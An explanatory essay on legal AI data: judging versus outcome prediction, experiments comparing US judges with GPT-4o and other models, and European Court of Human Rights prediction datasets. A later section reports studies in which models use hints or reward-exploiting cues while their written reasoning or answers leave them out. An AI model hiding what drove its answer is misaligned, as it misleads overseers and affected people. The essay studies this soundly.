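# What data could teach a model to reason like a judge rather than predict outcomes

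## Reasons, results and what a model learns from legal text

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can learn two different skills from legal text. One is outcome prediction, which means guessing a court's result from information about the case; the research literature calls it legal judgment prediction. The other is justification, which means giving reasons from law and fact that would support a decision. A model can become good at outcome prediction and still be unable to give a losing party a useful explanation of why they lost. Legal data range from bare tables of results to full transcripts of argument, and they differ a good deal in which skill they can train.

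### What a judge does

Suppose a tenant sues a landlord for the return of a $2,000 deposit, and the landlord says the tenant ruined the carpet. The judge (in some courts, a jury) first finds the facts: what state the carpet was in, and when the landlord sent the tenant a list of deductions. The judge then identifies the issues, which are the questions that decide the case. Here they are whether the damage goes beyond ordinary wear and whether the list arrived in time. Next the judge states the rule, which may come from a statute (a law passed by a legislature) or from earlier decisions. Suppose the rule is that a landlord keeps the deposit only if the damage goes beyond ordinary wear and the list arrived within 30 days. The judge applies the rule to the facts, reaches a result, and should then answer the losing side's argument. If the list arrived on day 45, the judge should explain that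 the landlord loses however bad the carpet is.

Each of these steps can go wrong on its own. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a Vermont justice of the peace who heard one farmer's suit against another for breaking a churn. The justice found nothing about churns in the statutes and ruled for the defendant, missing that the case was about damage to property. *The architecture of argument*, an Australian article on legal writing from the Judicial Commission of NSW, lists more ordinary failings, such as not separating the issues, or reporting each party's version without sorting the credible from the implausible.

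Before a court decides a case, each party files a brief, a written argument for its side. The court usually explains its decision in an opinion, called a judgment in many countries. The holding is the point of law that the court had to decide to reach its result, and later courts may have to follow it. An earlier decision that a court must or may follow is a precedent. The loser can often appeal to a higher court, which mostly accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for errors of law. The higher court either affirms the result, letting it stand, or reverses it.

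Lawyers spend much of their time distinguishing precedents, that is, explaining why an earlier decision does not govern the present case. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described how a court can narrow the rule in a precedent by finding an exception that nobody had considered, or widen it by dropping a restriction. There is no single method for extracting the rule from a past case, although Hart thought there is very little doubt about the rule in the vast majority of cases. A list of past cases and their results therefore does not contain the rules, so somebody has to supply them.

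### Law as prediction, and Hart's reply

Holmes argued that people pay lawyers because courts can call on the power of the state and clients want to know when that power will be used against them, so the object of legal study is prediction. He asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, meaning someone who cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to stay out of jail. For that person, a legal duty is only a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does or omits certain things. By "the law" Holmes meant only "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

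Even a predictor of this kind needs to know which facts matter. Holmes's lawyer does not mention that the client wore a white hat when making the contract, because the lawyer knows enough law to see that the court would act the same way whatever the client wore. A statistical model selects facts by correlation, so if people in white hats happened to win more often in the records, it would use the hat to predict the outcome.

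Holmes also distrusted the reasons that courts publish. "You can give any conclusion a logical form," he said, and he thought a judgment about competing social interests lay behind the logic, often one the judge had never stated or even noticed. But he wanted judges to state openly what social end a rule serves, and he found it revolting that a rule should survive from the time of Henry IV through blind imitation of the past. The same complaint would apply to a program that only reproduced old results.

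Hart objected that the predictive account describes law from an observer's point of view. In Hart's *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of the same book, the judge who punishes someone for breaking a rule takes the rule as a guide and the breach as the reason for punishing. An observer may correctly note that judges usually punish such people, but that is no use to a judge who has yet to decide. A judge who tried to settle a case by forecasting the ruling would find that the forecast depended on the judge's own choice. Finnis (2007), in *On Hart's Ways*, quotes Hart as saying that a judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision".

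Finnis traces the same idea to a 1958 article by Hart and the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who argued that people know what they intend to do from their reasons for doing it rather than from observing their past behaviour. Finnis thinks the article partly undermines this point, because the certainty it describes is still certainty about what will happen. He still accepts the distinction between deciding and forecasting.

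Hart conceded that where a rule is vague at the edges, a guarded prediction is often the best a lawyer can give. But he thought such predictions work mainly because courts treat rules as standards. Similarly, we can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally because the player accepts the rule.

Hart also made an argument about games that applies to training data. In a game with an official scorer whose rulings are final, the players can still apply the scoring rule to say what the score ought to be, and the scorer can still get it wrong. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer chooses, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", and their statements about the score could only be predictions of the scorer's rulings. A dataset that takes the court's result as the correct answer in every case treats law as scorer's discretion.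 When a court has misread a statute, such a dataset counts a model's correct reading as an error.

Hart distinguished following a rule from merely getting the right answer by comparing an adult chess player with a baby who happens to push the piece to the right square. The adult may not have thought about the rule before moving, but differs from the baby because he would cite the rule if somebody challenged the move, and objects when others break it. One can try similar tests on a model by questioning its answers and changing the facts. Hart admitted that such tests are fallible, since a person can pretend afterwards to have acted on a rule.

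### Reaching a decision and defending it

Legal writers had disagreed for decades about that possibility of pretence. Formalists held that decisions follow from rules by logic. The American legal realists answered that judges often start from a hunch and look for supporting rules later. Richard Wasserstrom, in *The Judicial Decision* (1961), argued that the two camps were describing separate processes, discovery and justification. Discovery is how a judge reaches a conclusion, and hunches, moods and personality may all play a part in it. Justification is how the judge shows that the conclusion is a good one. He gave the example of a scientist who writes 1,000 chemical formulas on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces a cancer vaccine. The method of selection is absurd, but tests can still show whether the vaccine works. Wasserstrom proposed a two-level test for legal decisions,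 in which the decision must rest on a rule of law and considerations of justice bear directly on whether it is justified. He admitted that this made the procedure imprecise at some important points.

Not everyone separates discovery from justification so sharply. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, draws on the legal theorist Bruce Anderson, who argues that testing a tentative decision takes fresh insight and so involves discovery too. Silveira responds by distinguishing reasons, acts and processes within both discovery and justification. On this view, the arguments a judge publishes may be the ones that persuaded the judge, or others that the judge found afterwards and thought good enough.

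Stated reasons are faithful if they actually produced the decision. A justification can be sound without being faithful, and an experiment on US federal judges suggests that written reasons can leave out factors that affected the result. Opinions are therefore much better evidence of how courts defend decisions than of how judges reach them. A litigant reading a model's answer needs a sound justification, but an engineer who wants to know whether the model will behave the same way in the future needs faithful reasons.

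### What each stage of training rewards

Developers usually train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. It assigns a probability *p* to the piece that actually follows, and the training penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* falls. The result takes up only a few words of a 5,000-word opinion, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the recital of facts, the quotations from statutes and the argument. Pretraining on opinions therefore involves much more than predicting outcomes, but it rewards resemblance to the text, whatever the quality of the reasoning. If the model assigns the same probability to a weak argument from an opinion that a higher court later reversed as to a strong argument, the penalty is the same.

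Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The penalty is typically the same as in pretraining, so what the model learns from fine-tuning depends on what the examples contain. Examples that pair a summary of facts with the single word "affirm" or "reverse" train the model to predict outcomes, while examples that pair the facts and the parties' arguments with a reasoned opinion train it to write opinions.

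Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result matches the court's. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the equivalent in mathematics, where a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known value. It calls the method simple but brittle, because a correct solution in an unexpected format can score zero. The main alternative is a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps.

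The steps in legal work rarely have a single correct form, so people who score them often write a rubric, a list of specific points for grading an answer. A rubric for the deposit case might give credit for finding the date of the list, stating the 30-day rule and telling the landlord why the carpet does not help. It might also measure issue coverage, the share of the legal issues in a case that an answer identifies. Training requires far more grading than lawyers have time for, so people often use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answer.

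### A hundred appeals

Suppose a higher court hears 100 appeals in deposit cases and affirms 80 of them. Model A always answers "affirm". Model B works through the two-part test in each case and also matches the court 80 times. Model C answers "reverse" if a particular law firm filed the appeal and "affirm" otherwise. By coincidence, that firm filed exactly the 20 appeals in which Model B answers "reverse". An outcome reward gives one point for each answer that matches the court's decision.

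| Court's result | Appeals | A: always "affirm" | B: applies the test | C: looks at the law firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| Reversed | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total matches | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

All three models score 80, which is also the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common result. This baseline can be high in real collections of cases too. The reward also would not push a model like A towards the legal test. B answers "reverse" in 20 appeals and matches the court in ten of them, so it would score the same if it answered "affirm" in all 20.

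We can distinguish A from B by scoring the affirmed and reversed appeals separately and averaging the two rates. A gets 50% (100% and 0%) and B gets 68.75% (87.5% and 50%). But B and C give the same answer in all 100 appeals, so any score based only on answers and results will be the same for both. New cases could show a difference between them, for instance if the firm took on different clients, and so could reading their reasons.

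Something like this does happen in training, at least with small models on puzzles and mathematics. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small open models with an outcome reward and examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. To test whether the reasoning affected the answer, they cut it off at successive points and forced an answer. If the final answer was as likely after a few words as after the whole text, the reasoning had made no difference. They also removed the answer from the reasoning, gave the rest to a second model, and checked whether it reached the same answer with and without the original question.

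In the main experiment, on 40 tasks, the first measure fell during training on 19 and the second on 17. On 18 tasks the first measure ended close to zero, meaning the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasons. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A small amount of training on high-quality worked reasoning, before the reinforcement learning, raised both measures substantially, which is relevant to anyone choosing legal data. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy.

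Right answers can also come with wrong reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that a small model trained with an outcome reward scored much lower on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, when a correct solution had to include valid reasoning. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so it is hard to guess. An appeal in the example above has only two possible results, so right answers with wrong reasoning are probably far more common in law.

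### Four questions for any source of legal data

The example suggests what to ask of a body of legal text before training a model on it.

1. Does it contain reasons, or only results? A table of 100 appeals and their outcomes cannot separate B from C. Opinions at least contain something that a grader could compare with B's analysis.

2. Did someone write the reasons before the decision or after it? A lawyer writes a brief while the result is still open, though the lawyer's side is fixed. A judge generally finishes an opinion once the result is known, and can pick the arguments that suit it.

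3. Does it show the losing argument and why that argument failed? The landlord with the ruined carpet had a point, and a model that never sees such points raised and answered gets little practice at the last step of judging.

4. Can anyone check a reason without looking at the result? In formal logic this is partly possible. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a training method that scores a model's proofs separately from its final answer, although the checks do not cover every step written in ordinary language. Law has a few checks of its own. An invented citation, a reference to a case or statute that does not exist, will fail a search of a good database. A misused citation refers to a real source that does not support the point, so somebody has to read the source to catch it. That is easier when the system uses retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model before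 it answers, because the text is then at hand. And whether the landlord's list arrived on day 45 is a matter for the case file, whoever won.

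## An experiment on federal judges, repeated with language models

A model can learn from judges' decisions or from their published reasons. The choice would hardly matter if the reasons explained the decisions. Formalists think they largely do, and that judges should follow rules and precedents. Legal realists think morality, policy and feelings about the parties also influence judges, and many of them think this makes the law better. A model trained on decisions would pick up whatever influences judges, while a model trained on published reasons would mostly learn the formalist account.

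### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which repeated the experiment with language models, describes the materials in detail. The real defendant was Momčilo Perišić, chief of the general staff of the Yugoslav army, who had supported the Bosnian Serb army while it was attacking Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting those crimes. Its appeals chamber reversed the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. The judges in the experiment had to decide whether the law requires specific direction.

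Each judge received the agreed facts, a brief from each side, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision. For half of the judges, that decision held that specific direction is not required, which supports affirming the conviction. For the other half, it held that specific direction is required, which supports reversing. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Each judge saw only one of the four combinations of precedent and defendant.

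The precedent had no detectable effect, while the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

Spamann and Klöhn found that the judges' short written explanations never mentioned the defendants' characteristics, even though these had a large influence on the group's decisions. By Posner and Saran's count, 61% of the judges referred to precedent, which had no measurable influence on those decisions, while 34% referred to the statute and 16% to policy.

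The explanations still helped Spamann and Klöhn correct the data for three judges, who had recorded a decision to reverse but gave reasons for affirming. Without the explanations, these three errors would have been treated as correct answers. In the corrected data, which cover 31 judges, 14 of 15 affirmed Vuković's conviction and 9 of 16 affirmed Horvat's, a gap of 37 percentage points.

Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the opposite pattern, with the students' decisions depending on the precedent and not on sympathy. The students also differed from the judges in which documents they opened and in what they wrote.

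### The same appeal for GPT-4o

Posner and Saran first used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran it 25 times on each version of the case, with some randomness switched on, and asked for a decision and a one-paragraph rationale. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent, but it received the facts and briefs in full. The table gives the share of decisions that affirmed the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

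| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 4 of 10 (40%) | about 91% | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 5 of 6 (83%) | about 60% | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 7 of 7 (100%) | about 92% | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 7 of 8 (88%) | about 61% | 18 of 25 (72%) |

GPT-4o affirmed 98% of the time when the precedent supported affirming and 76% when it supported reversing. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The model mentioned precedent in 99% of its rationales and never mentioned policy, and no rationale contradicted the decision it accompanied.

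The judges' column needs some caution. Six of their eight reversals come from the first row, where ten judges had a sympathetic defendant and a precedent against him. When the precedent supported reversing, the two defendants did about equally well. The judges were also more likely to affirm Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured him than when it did not, which neither formalism nor realism predicts. Posner and Saran attribute this to the small sample. The precedent was also only persuasive, so the judges were free to depart from it. Still, other experiments have also found that law has a weak effect. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2023) reviews the few that test this directly and calls the effect "puzzlingly weak".

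### Trying to make the model act like a federal judge

Posner and Saran then tried several prompts to bring GPT-4o closer to the judges. In one, they asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would affirm. It answered 18 (72%) for three versions of the case and 17 (68%) for the fourth, while the real rates ran from 40% to 100%. GPT-4o could write a competent legal rationale but could barely predict how judges would vote, whereas the usual worry is that a model will predict outcomes without reasoning like a judge.

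Next they told the model that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. Which defendant the case involved still made no significant difference, and the effect of the precedent disappeared. The model often mentioned Horvat's later conduct in its rationales but dismissed it. In one, it wrote that his reconciliation work was notable but did not "mitigate the severity of his actions during the war".

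They also gave GPT-4o a famous law review article by Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies disagree about one case, and asked how each would decide Horvat's appeal. The model predicted two votes to affirm, two to reverse and one abstention, but it couldn't decide by those philosophies itself. When Posner and Saran told it to adopt each philosophy, it affirmed every time. As a realist, it used policy arguments to explain why the precedent was right.

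Only one prompt made GPT-4o's answers depend on the defendant. In that prompt, Posner and Saran asked the model to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court had been correct. They describe this sensitivity as a step towards human judging, but they also report that the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, while the human judges leaned the other way.

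The original results may also reflect a bias towards affirming. GPT-4o affirmed 76% of the time when the precedent supported reversing, compared with about 60% for the students. Higher courts affirm most of the decisions they review, so a model trained on legal text may lean towards affirming regardless of the materials, like Model A in the example of a hundred appeals. Under the scholar prompt, which left out the words "affirm" and "reverse", GPT-4o disagreed with the trial court much more often when the precedent supported reversing. This suggests that some of the lean came from the role and wording of the original prompt.

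Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with newer models and different randomness settings. In 12 of 14 repetitions, the model's affirmance rates were closer to the students' than to the judges', with GPT-4.1 the exception at both settings. In eight runs the model read every document in full. Three of these showed a sympathy effect in the same direction as the judges', and one showed the opposite effect. Posner and Saran suggest that the earlier summaries had removed the cues about the defendant, but those cues were in the facts and briefs, which GPT-4o had received unaltered.

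Their figures for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the set, do not support their suggestion that newer models lean towards affirming. On average across the four versions, a model that always affirmed would differ from the judges by 22 points, and one that always followed the precedent would differ by 58. Gemini 3 Pro differed by 58 points at one setting and 60 at the other, so it must have reversed nearly every time the precedent supported reversing.

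A model might do well because its training data described the experiment. Posner and Saran think this unlikely, because GPT-4o could not identify the study when shown the materials and they see no reason why it would imitate students in particular. Failing to identify the study is weak evidence, since training text can influence a model's answers even when the model cannot identify the text. Stronger evidence is that GPT-4o affirmed Perišić's conviction in 87 of 100 runs, although the real appeals chamber reversed it. A model that had memorized the case should have leaned towards reversing. The worry is more serious for later models, because Posner and Saran's working paper *Judge AI*, which contains the main findings, has been public since January 2025.

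### A car accident and a cap on damages

US judges do not ordinarily hear war crimes appeals. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) used a more routine dispute. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages for a woman badly hurt while her friend was driving. Her pain, disfigurement and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas capped damages for such losses at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap.

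Judges told they sat in Wyoming had to apply a rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. Those told they sat in South Dakota had to apply a standard, under which the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case governs. The designers took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic. The results gave at best weak evidence that the law mattered. Sympathy had no detectable effect this time, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the size of the gap between Horvat and Vuković.

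In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. In all 200 runs, it gave the answer that the designers counted as correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and GPT-4o scored 90%.

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, which means it chose the law of the friends' home state every time. Posner and Saran suspect that it treated this as the right answer regardless of the governing doctrine. It would have scored 100% on a test with only South Dakota cases.

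The judges applied the cap 31% of the time, although on the designers' reading the law called for it 46% of the time. They were most reluctant in South Dakota. When the standard there called for the cap, only 18% applied it if the plaintiff was the more sympathetic party, and 33% if the defendant was. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to compensate a disfigured woman for only a third of her losses. Most of the opinions do not mention how the cap would affect her.

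### Better judge or worse judge

On one reading, the models are better judges than the humans because they follow the law and ignore what is legally irrelevant. GPT-5's perfect score is the best evidence for this, but it overstates the gap. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, since the materials allow a court to weigh other connections. One judge who chose Kansas law reasonably pointed out that the car was rented in Kansas and the plaintiff was treated there. Averaged over the four versions for each state, the judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77% of the time and gave the supposed South Dakota answer about 45% of the time. The Wyoming figure is the fairer comparison with GPT-5's 100%, and it still leaves GPT-5 well ahead, at least against judges who had 50 minutes and no clerks.

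The sentencing results also support this reading. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' sentences as a benchmark and found that every model tested came closer to it than the judges did. That shows consistency more than accuracy. Individual judges' sentences vary around their average, so a model whose sentences vary little can come closer to the benchmark by landing anywhere near the middle. If the judges as a group were too harsh, a model would score better for being just as harsh.

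On the other reading, the models are worse judges because they lack the judgment that tempers rules. Posner and Saran lean this way in *Judge AI*, arguing that GPT-4o decided like a law student and that nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a student might follow precedent more reliably than a judge in a one-hour exercise and still be much worse at running a trial, assessing witnesses or deciding a case that no precedent covers.

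The damages cap is a stronger example. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment. Posner and Saran count 14 state supreme courts that have struck down such caps. The judges who avoided the cap in the experiment may have been responding to the same objection that later led the court to strike it down. A model that applied the cap every time would have followed the law at the time but given nobody a reason to reconsider it.

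A study by Buccafusco, Wenger and Patel also suggests that models can be too rigid. They asked people and chatbots what would be reasonable in 25 situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026), the chatbots' answers were generally close to people's but more uniform, and they sometimes treated reasonableness as a fixed rule. The chatbots also often gave companies and government agencies more leeway than they gave individuals.

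A judge could have justified the departure in the accident case by writing that the South Dakota standard leaves room to avoid an unjust cap, and the defendant could have answered that argument on appeal. Freeing Horvat because he was sorry afterwards is much harder to justify in a published opinion. Posner and Saran mention that remorse might suggest he had lacked criminal intent, but no judge relied on that argument. A developer could reasonably want a model that makes the first kind of departure and says why. Training it on the judges' decisions would teach it to make both kinds, but their opinions, which mostly left out the cap's effect, would not teach it to explain either.

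### Do a model's reasons produce its answer?

Lawyers hope that having to write reasons makes judges deliberate more and keep closer to legal norms, as Katz and Zamir (2025) describe in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*. Giving reasons seems to have had little effect on GPT-4o's decisions, since the results were much the same when Posner and Saran asked it for a decision without a rationale.

Newer reasoning models write a long passage of working, often called thinking text, before they answer, so their reasons at least come first, unlike those in most judicial opinions. Several experiments have tested whether this working is faithful. As in the experiment on judges, researchers add a factor that should not matter, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention the factor. Each judge saw only one version of the appeal, so nobody can tell which judges the defendant's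 character swayed. But a model can answer the same question with and without the added factor, so researchers can identify which answers it changed.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 reasoning models with public weights acknowledge relying on hints. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. A model grader then read the model's written reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the hint. By this measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained very little of the variation. The rate was 53.9% when the hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor and 35.5% when it attributed the answer to the model itself in an earlier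 conversation.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, which accepted any matching phrase and sent only the remaining cases to model graders, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, while the main grader gave 53.9% on the same cases. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many cases the main grader did not count this as relying on the professor's view. A judge who notes a defendant's remorse, calls it irrelevant and then rules for the defendant would produce a similar record.

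According to Young, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same six kinds of hint, worded less explicitly, and found lower acknowledgement rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's test. Young attributes the higher rate to clearer hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate in a legal setting is unknown, and the influences there would usually be subtler than a sentence stating the answer.

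The final answer mentions the hint less often than the working does. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the workings and 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 such cases and found that only the working mentioned the hint in 55.4% of them, and only the answer did in 0.5%. A litigant would normally receive only the answer, so a court or company using such a model would have to keep the working to find out what had influenced the result.

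Training on results may make this worse. Chen and colleagues found that when reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for a higher score, the model disclosed using them less than 2% of the time. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that when models were trained on puzzles with an outcome reward, the written reasoning often had no influence on the answer. An outcome reward on court results would reward a model for using any cue that predicts the winner, without encouraging it to mention the cue.

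### Copying decisions and copying reasons

Suppose a developer had thousands of appeals decided the way the 31 judges decided theirs. A model trained only on the facts and results would learn that repentant defendants win more often. This would be correct as a prediction of outcomes, and useful to a defence lawyer deciding whether to appeal.

A model trained on the facts followed by the full opinion would learn to reach decisions on one basis and defend them on another. Some of the opinions would follow the precedent and others would explain it away, and the legal text would not show why a judge did one or the other. The defendant's remorse, described in the facts, would help predict which choice a judge made. Training would therefore push the model to use the remorse when choosing between the two arguments and then to write only about precedent. Posner and Saran see the same problem with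 any attempt to copy human judges completely, and find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting the result.

They gave a related reason for not fine-tuning GPT-4o on published opinions. Judges do not write about sympathy, so a model could learn at most a statistical association between kinds of case and results from their opinions. They think GPT-4o was formalist because it had absorbed the official story of judging from textbooks, opinions and popular accounts. They also mention the limits that developers build into models as a possible cause. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because everyone tested finished commercial models rather than comparing the same model before and after a particular stage of training.

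Removing the results from the training data would not solve the problem either, because the result is usually clear long before the end of an opinion. A developer can at least test for the problem by changing how much remorse the defendant shows, keeping the law and the relevant facts the same, and checking whether the decision changes. Ordinary court records do not contain such pairs of cases, so somebody has to write them.

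## Predicting results at the European Court of Human Rights

Writing matched pairs of cases takes time and court records are free, so most research on outcome prediction has used the records as they are. Many of the studies use judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects rights such as a fair trial (Article 6) and freedom of expression (Article 10). The judgments follow a fixed order, so a program can easily split them into the procedure, the facts, the parties' arguments, the Court's reasons and the result. In the usual experiment, a model reads the facts and predicts whether the Court found a violation.

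### From word counts to neural networks

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) used 584 cases about torture, fair trials and private life. The Court had found a violation in half of them, so random guessing would score about 50%. The program counted phrases of up to four words, grouped related phrases into topics, and learned how strongly each phrase or topic pointed towards a violation. At its best, it matched the Court in 79% of cases. Some of what it learned agrees with the Court's case law. For example, a state's failure to enforce its own courts' judgments pointed towards a violation of the right to a fair trial. But a list of weighted phrases can only record that such complaints usually succeed, and contains no reason why they should.

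The facts of a case predicted the result better than the section containing the legal arguments, which scored only 62%. Aletras and colleagues took this as some support for legal realism, with several caveats. The evidence is weak, because 360 of the 584 cases had no legal section in the extracted text. Aletras and colleagues attributed the missing sections to cases that the Court had refused to consider, but only 292 cases in the data ended without a violation, so this cannot explain all 360.

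In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (2019), Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras trained and tested neural networks on a much larger set of about 11,500 cases, keeping those from 2014 to 2018 for the test. They reported F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of a model's "violation" answers that are right with the share of actual violations it finds. They calculated the same score for "no violation" and averaged the two. Their best model scored 82.0, against 71.8 for the older word-count method. A model that always answered "violation" would have been right in 66% of the test cases but scored only 39.7, because it would never have found a case without a violation.

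The model did worse at predicting which articles the state had violated (60.0), and it almost always missed articles with few training examples. Hiding the names of people and places lowered its main score by about two points, suggesting it relied on them slightly. Chalkidis and colleagues wrote that their models "provide no justification for their predictions".

A model can predict outcomes without using any legal text. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, used a table of features of US Supreme Court cases, such as the type of issue, the lower court that had heard the case and how each judge had voted before. Using only information available before each decision, their model correctly predicted 70.2% of results over two centuries of cases. Over the last century it beat a baseline built from the most common results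 by nearly five percentage points. Such a model doesn't use the parties' arguments, so it could not help a lawyer decide what to argue in a brief.

Researchers still build datasets of this kind. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) is a benchmark for predicting how much money the European Court awards for harm other than financial loss.

### How the result gets into the facts

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7% of them actually predicted court decisions. They distinguish three tasks that researchers had called prediction. Identifying a result means finding it in a judgment that states it. Categorising means sorting finished judgments by result, after removing the passages that state it. Forecasting means working out the result from information that existed before the decision. Katz and his colleagues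 were forecasting, while the European studies above were categorising.

The difference matters because the court that decides a case also writes the statement of facts. Suppose the judge in the deposit case rules for the tenant because the landlord's list arrived late. The judgment will give the date of the list precisely and may mention the carpet only in passing. If the landlord had won, it would probably describe the carpet at length. A model could learn that a long description of damage means the landlord won, which would be useless to a tenant who has not yet been to court.

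Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might shape its account of the facts to fit the result. They replied that it mostly takes the facts from national courts and that the parties rarely dispute them. This is a good reason to believe the facts are true, but a court can still reveal the result by choosing which true facts to include.

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a much cruder leak in the 2019 dataset. About 2,600 of the roughly 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected them without considering the merits, for instance because the applicant had complained too late. The dataset labelled them all as "no violation". The facts in these cases almost always open with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In other judgments that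 information comes in an earlier section, which the dataset left out. The word "represented", which appears in the standard sentence, therefore predicted the "no violation" label, and adding it to the facts of a case with a violation flipped the models' predictions.

Paragraph numbers leaked the result in the same way, because the earlier section raises them for the facts. A model trained on the original text scored 81.2, but only 51.2 when Santosh and colleagues removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases.

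They then tried to train a model that ignored such cues. They used simple decision trees to find the most predictive words, and an expert on the Court identified which of these were legally irrelevant. While the main model learned to predict results, a second network learned to predict the irrelevant words, the country and the length of the facts from the main model's internal representation of the case. In simplified form, the main model minimised *L*(result) − *λL*(cue), where each *L* is a prediction error and *λ* sets the weight of the second error. This pushed the main model to predict the result from a representation that contained as little information as possible about the cues.

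To see whether this helped, they estimated which paragraphs most influenced each prediction and compared them with the paragraphs the expert had marked as relevant.

| Training | Score on results (F1) | Overlap with the expert's paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| None (paragraphs chosen at random) | – | 28.2% |
| Original text | 81.2 | 29.7% |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 82.7 | 31.5% |
| Other cues also suppressed | 81.5 | 34.5% |

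The paragraphs that the model trained on the original text relied on matched the expert's choices barely more than randomly chosen paragraphs would. Suppressing the cues improved the overlap by a few points, but the expert had marked only a small number of cases and the method for estimating influence is imperfect. The score for predicting results hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the change in overlap.

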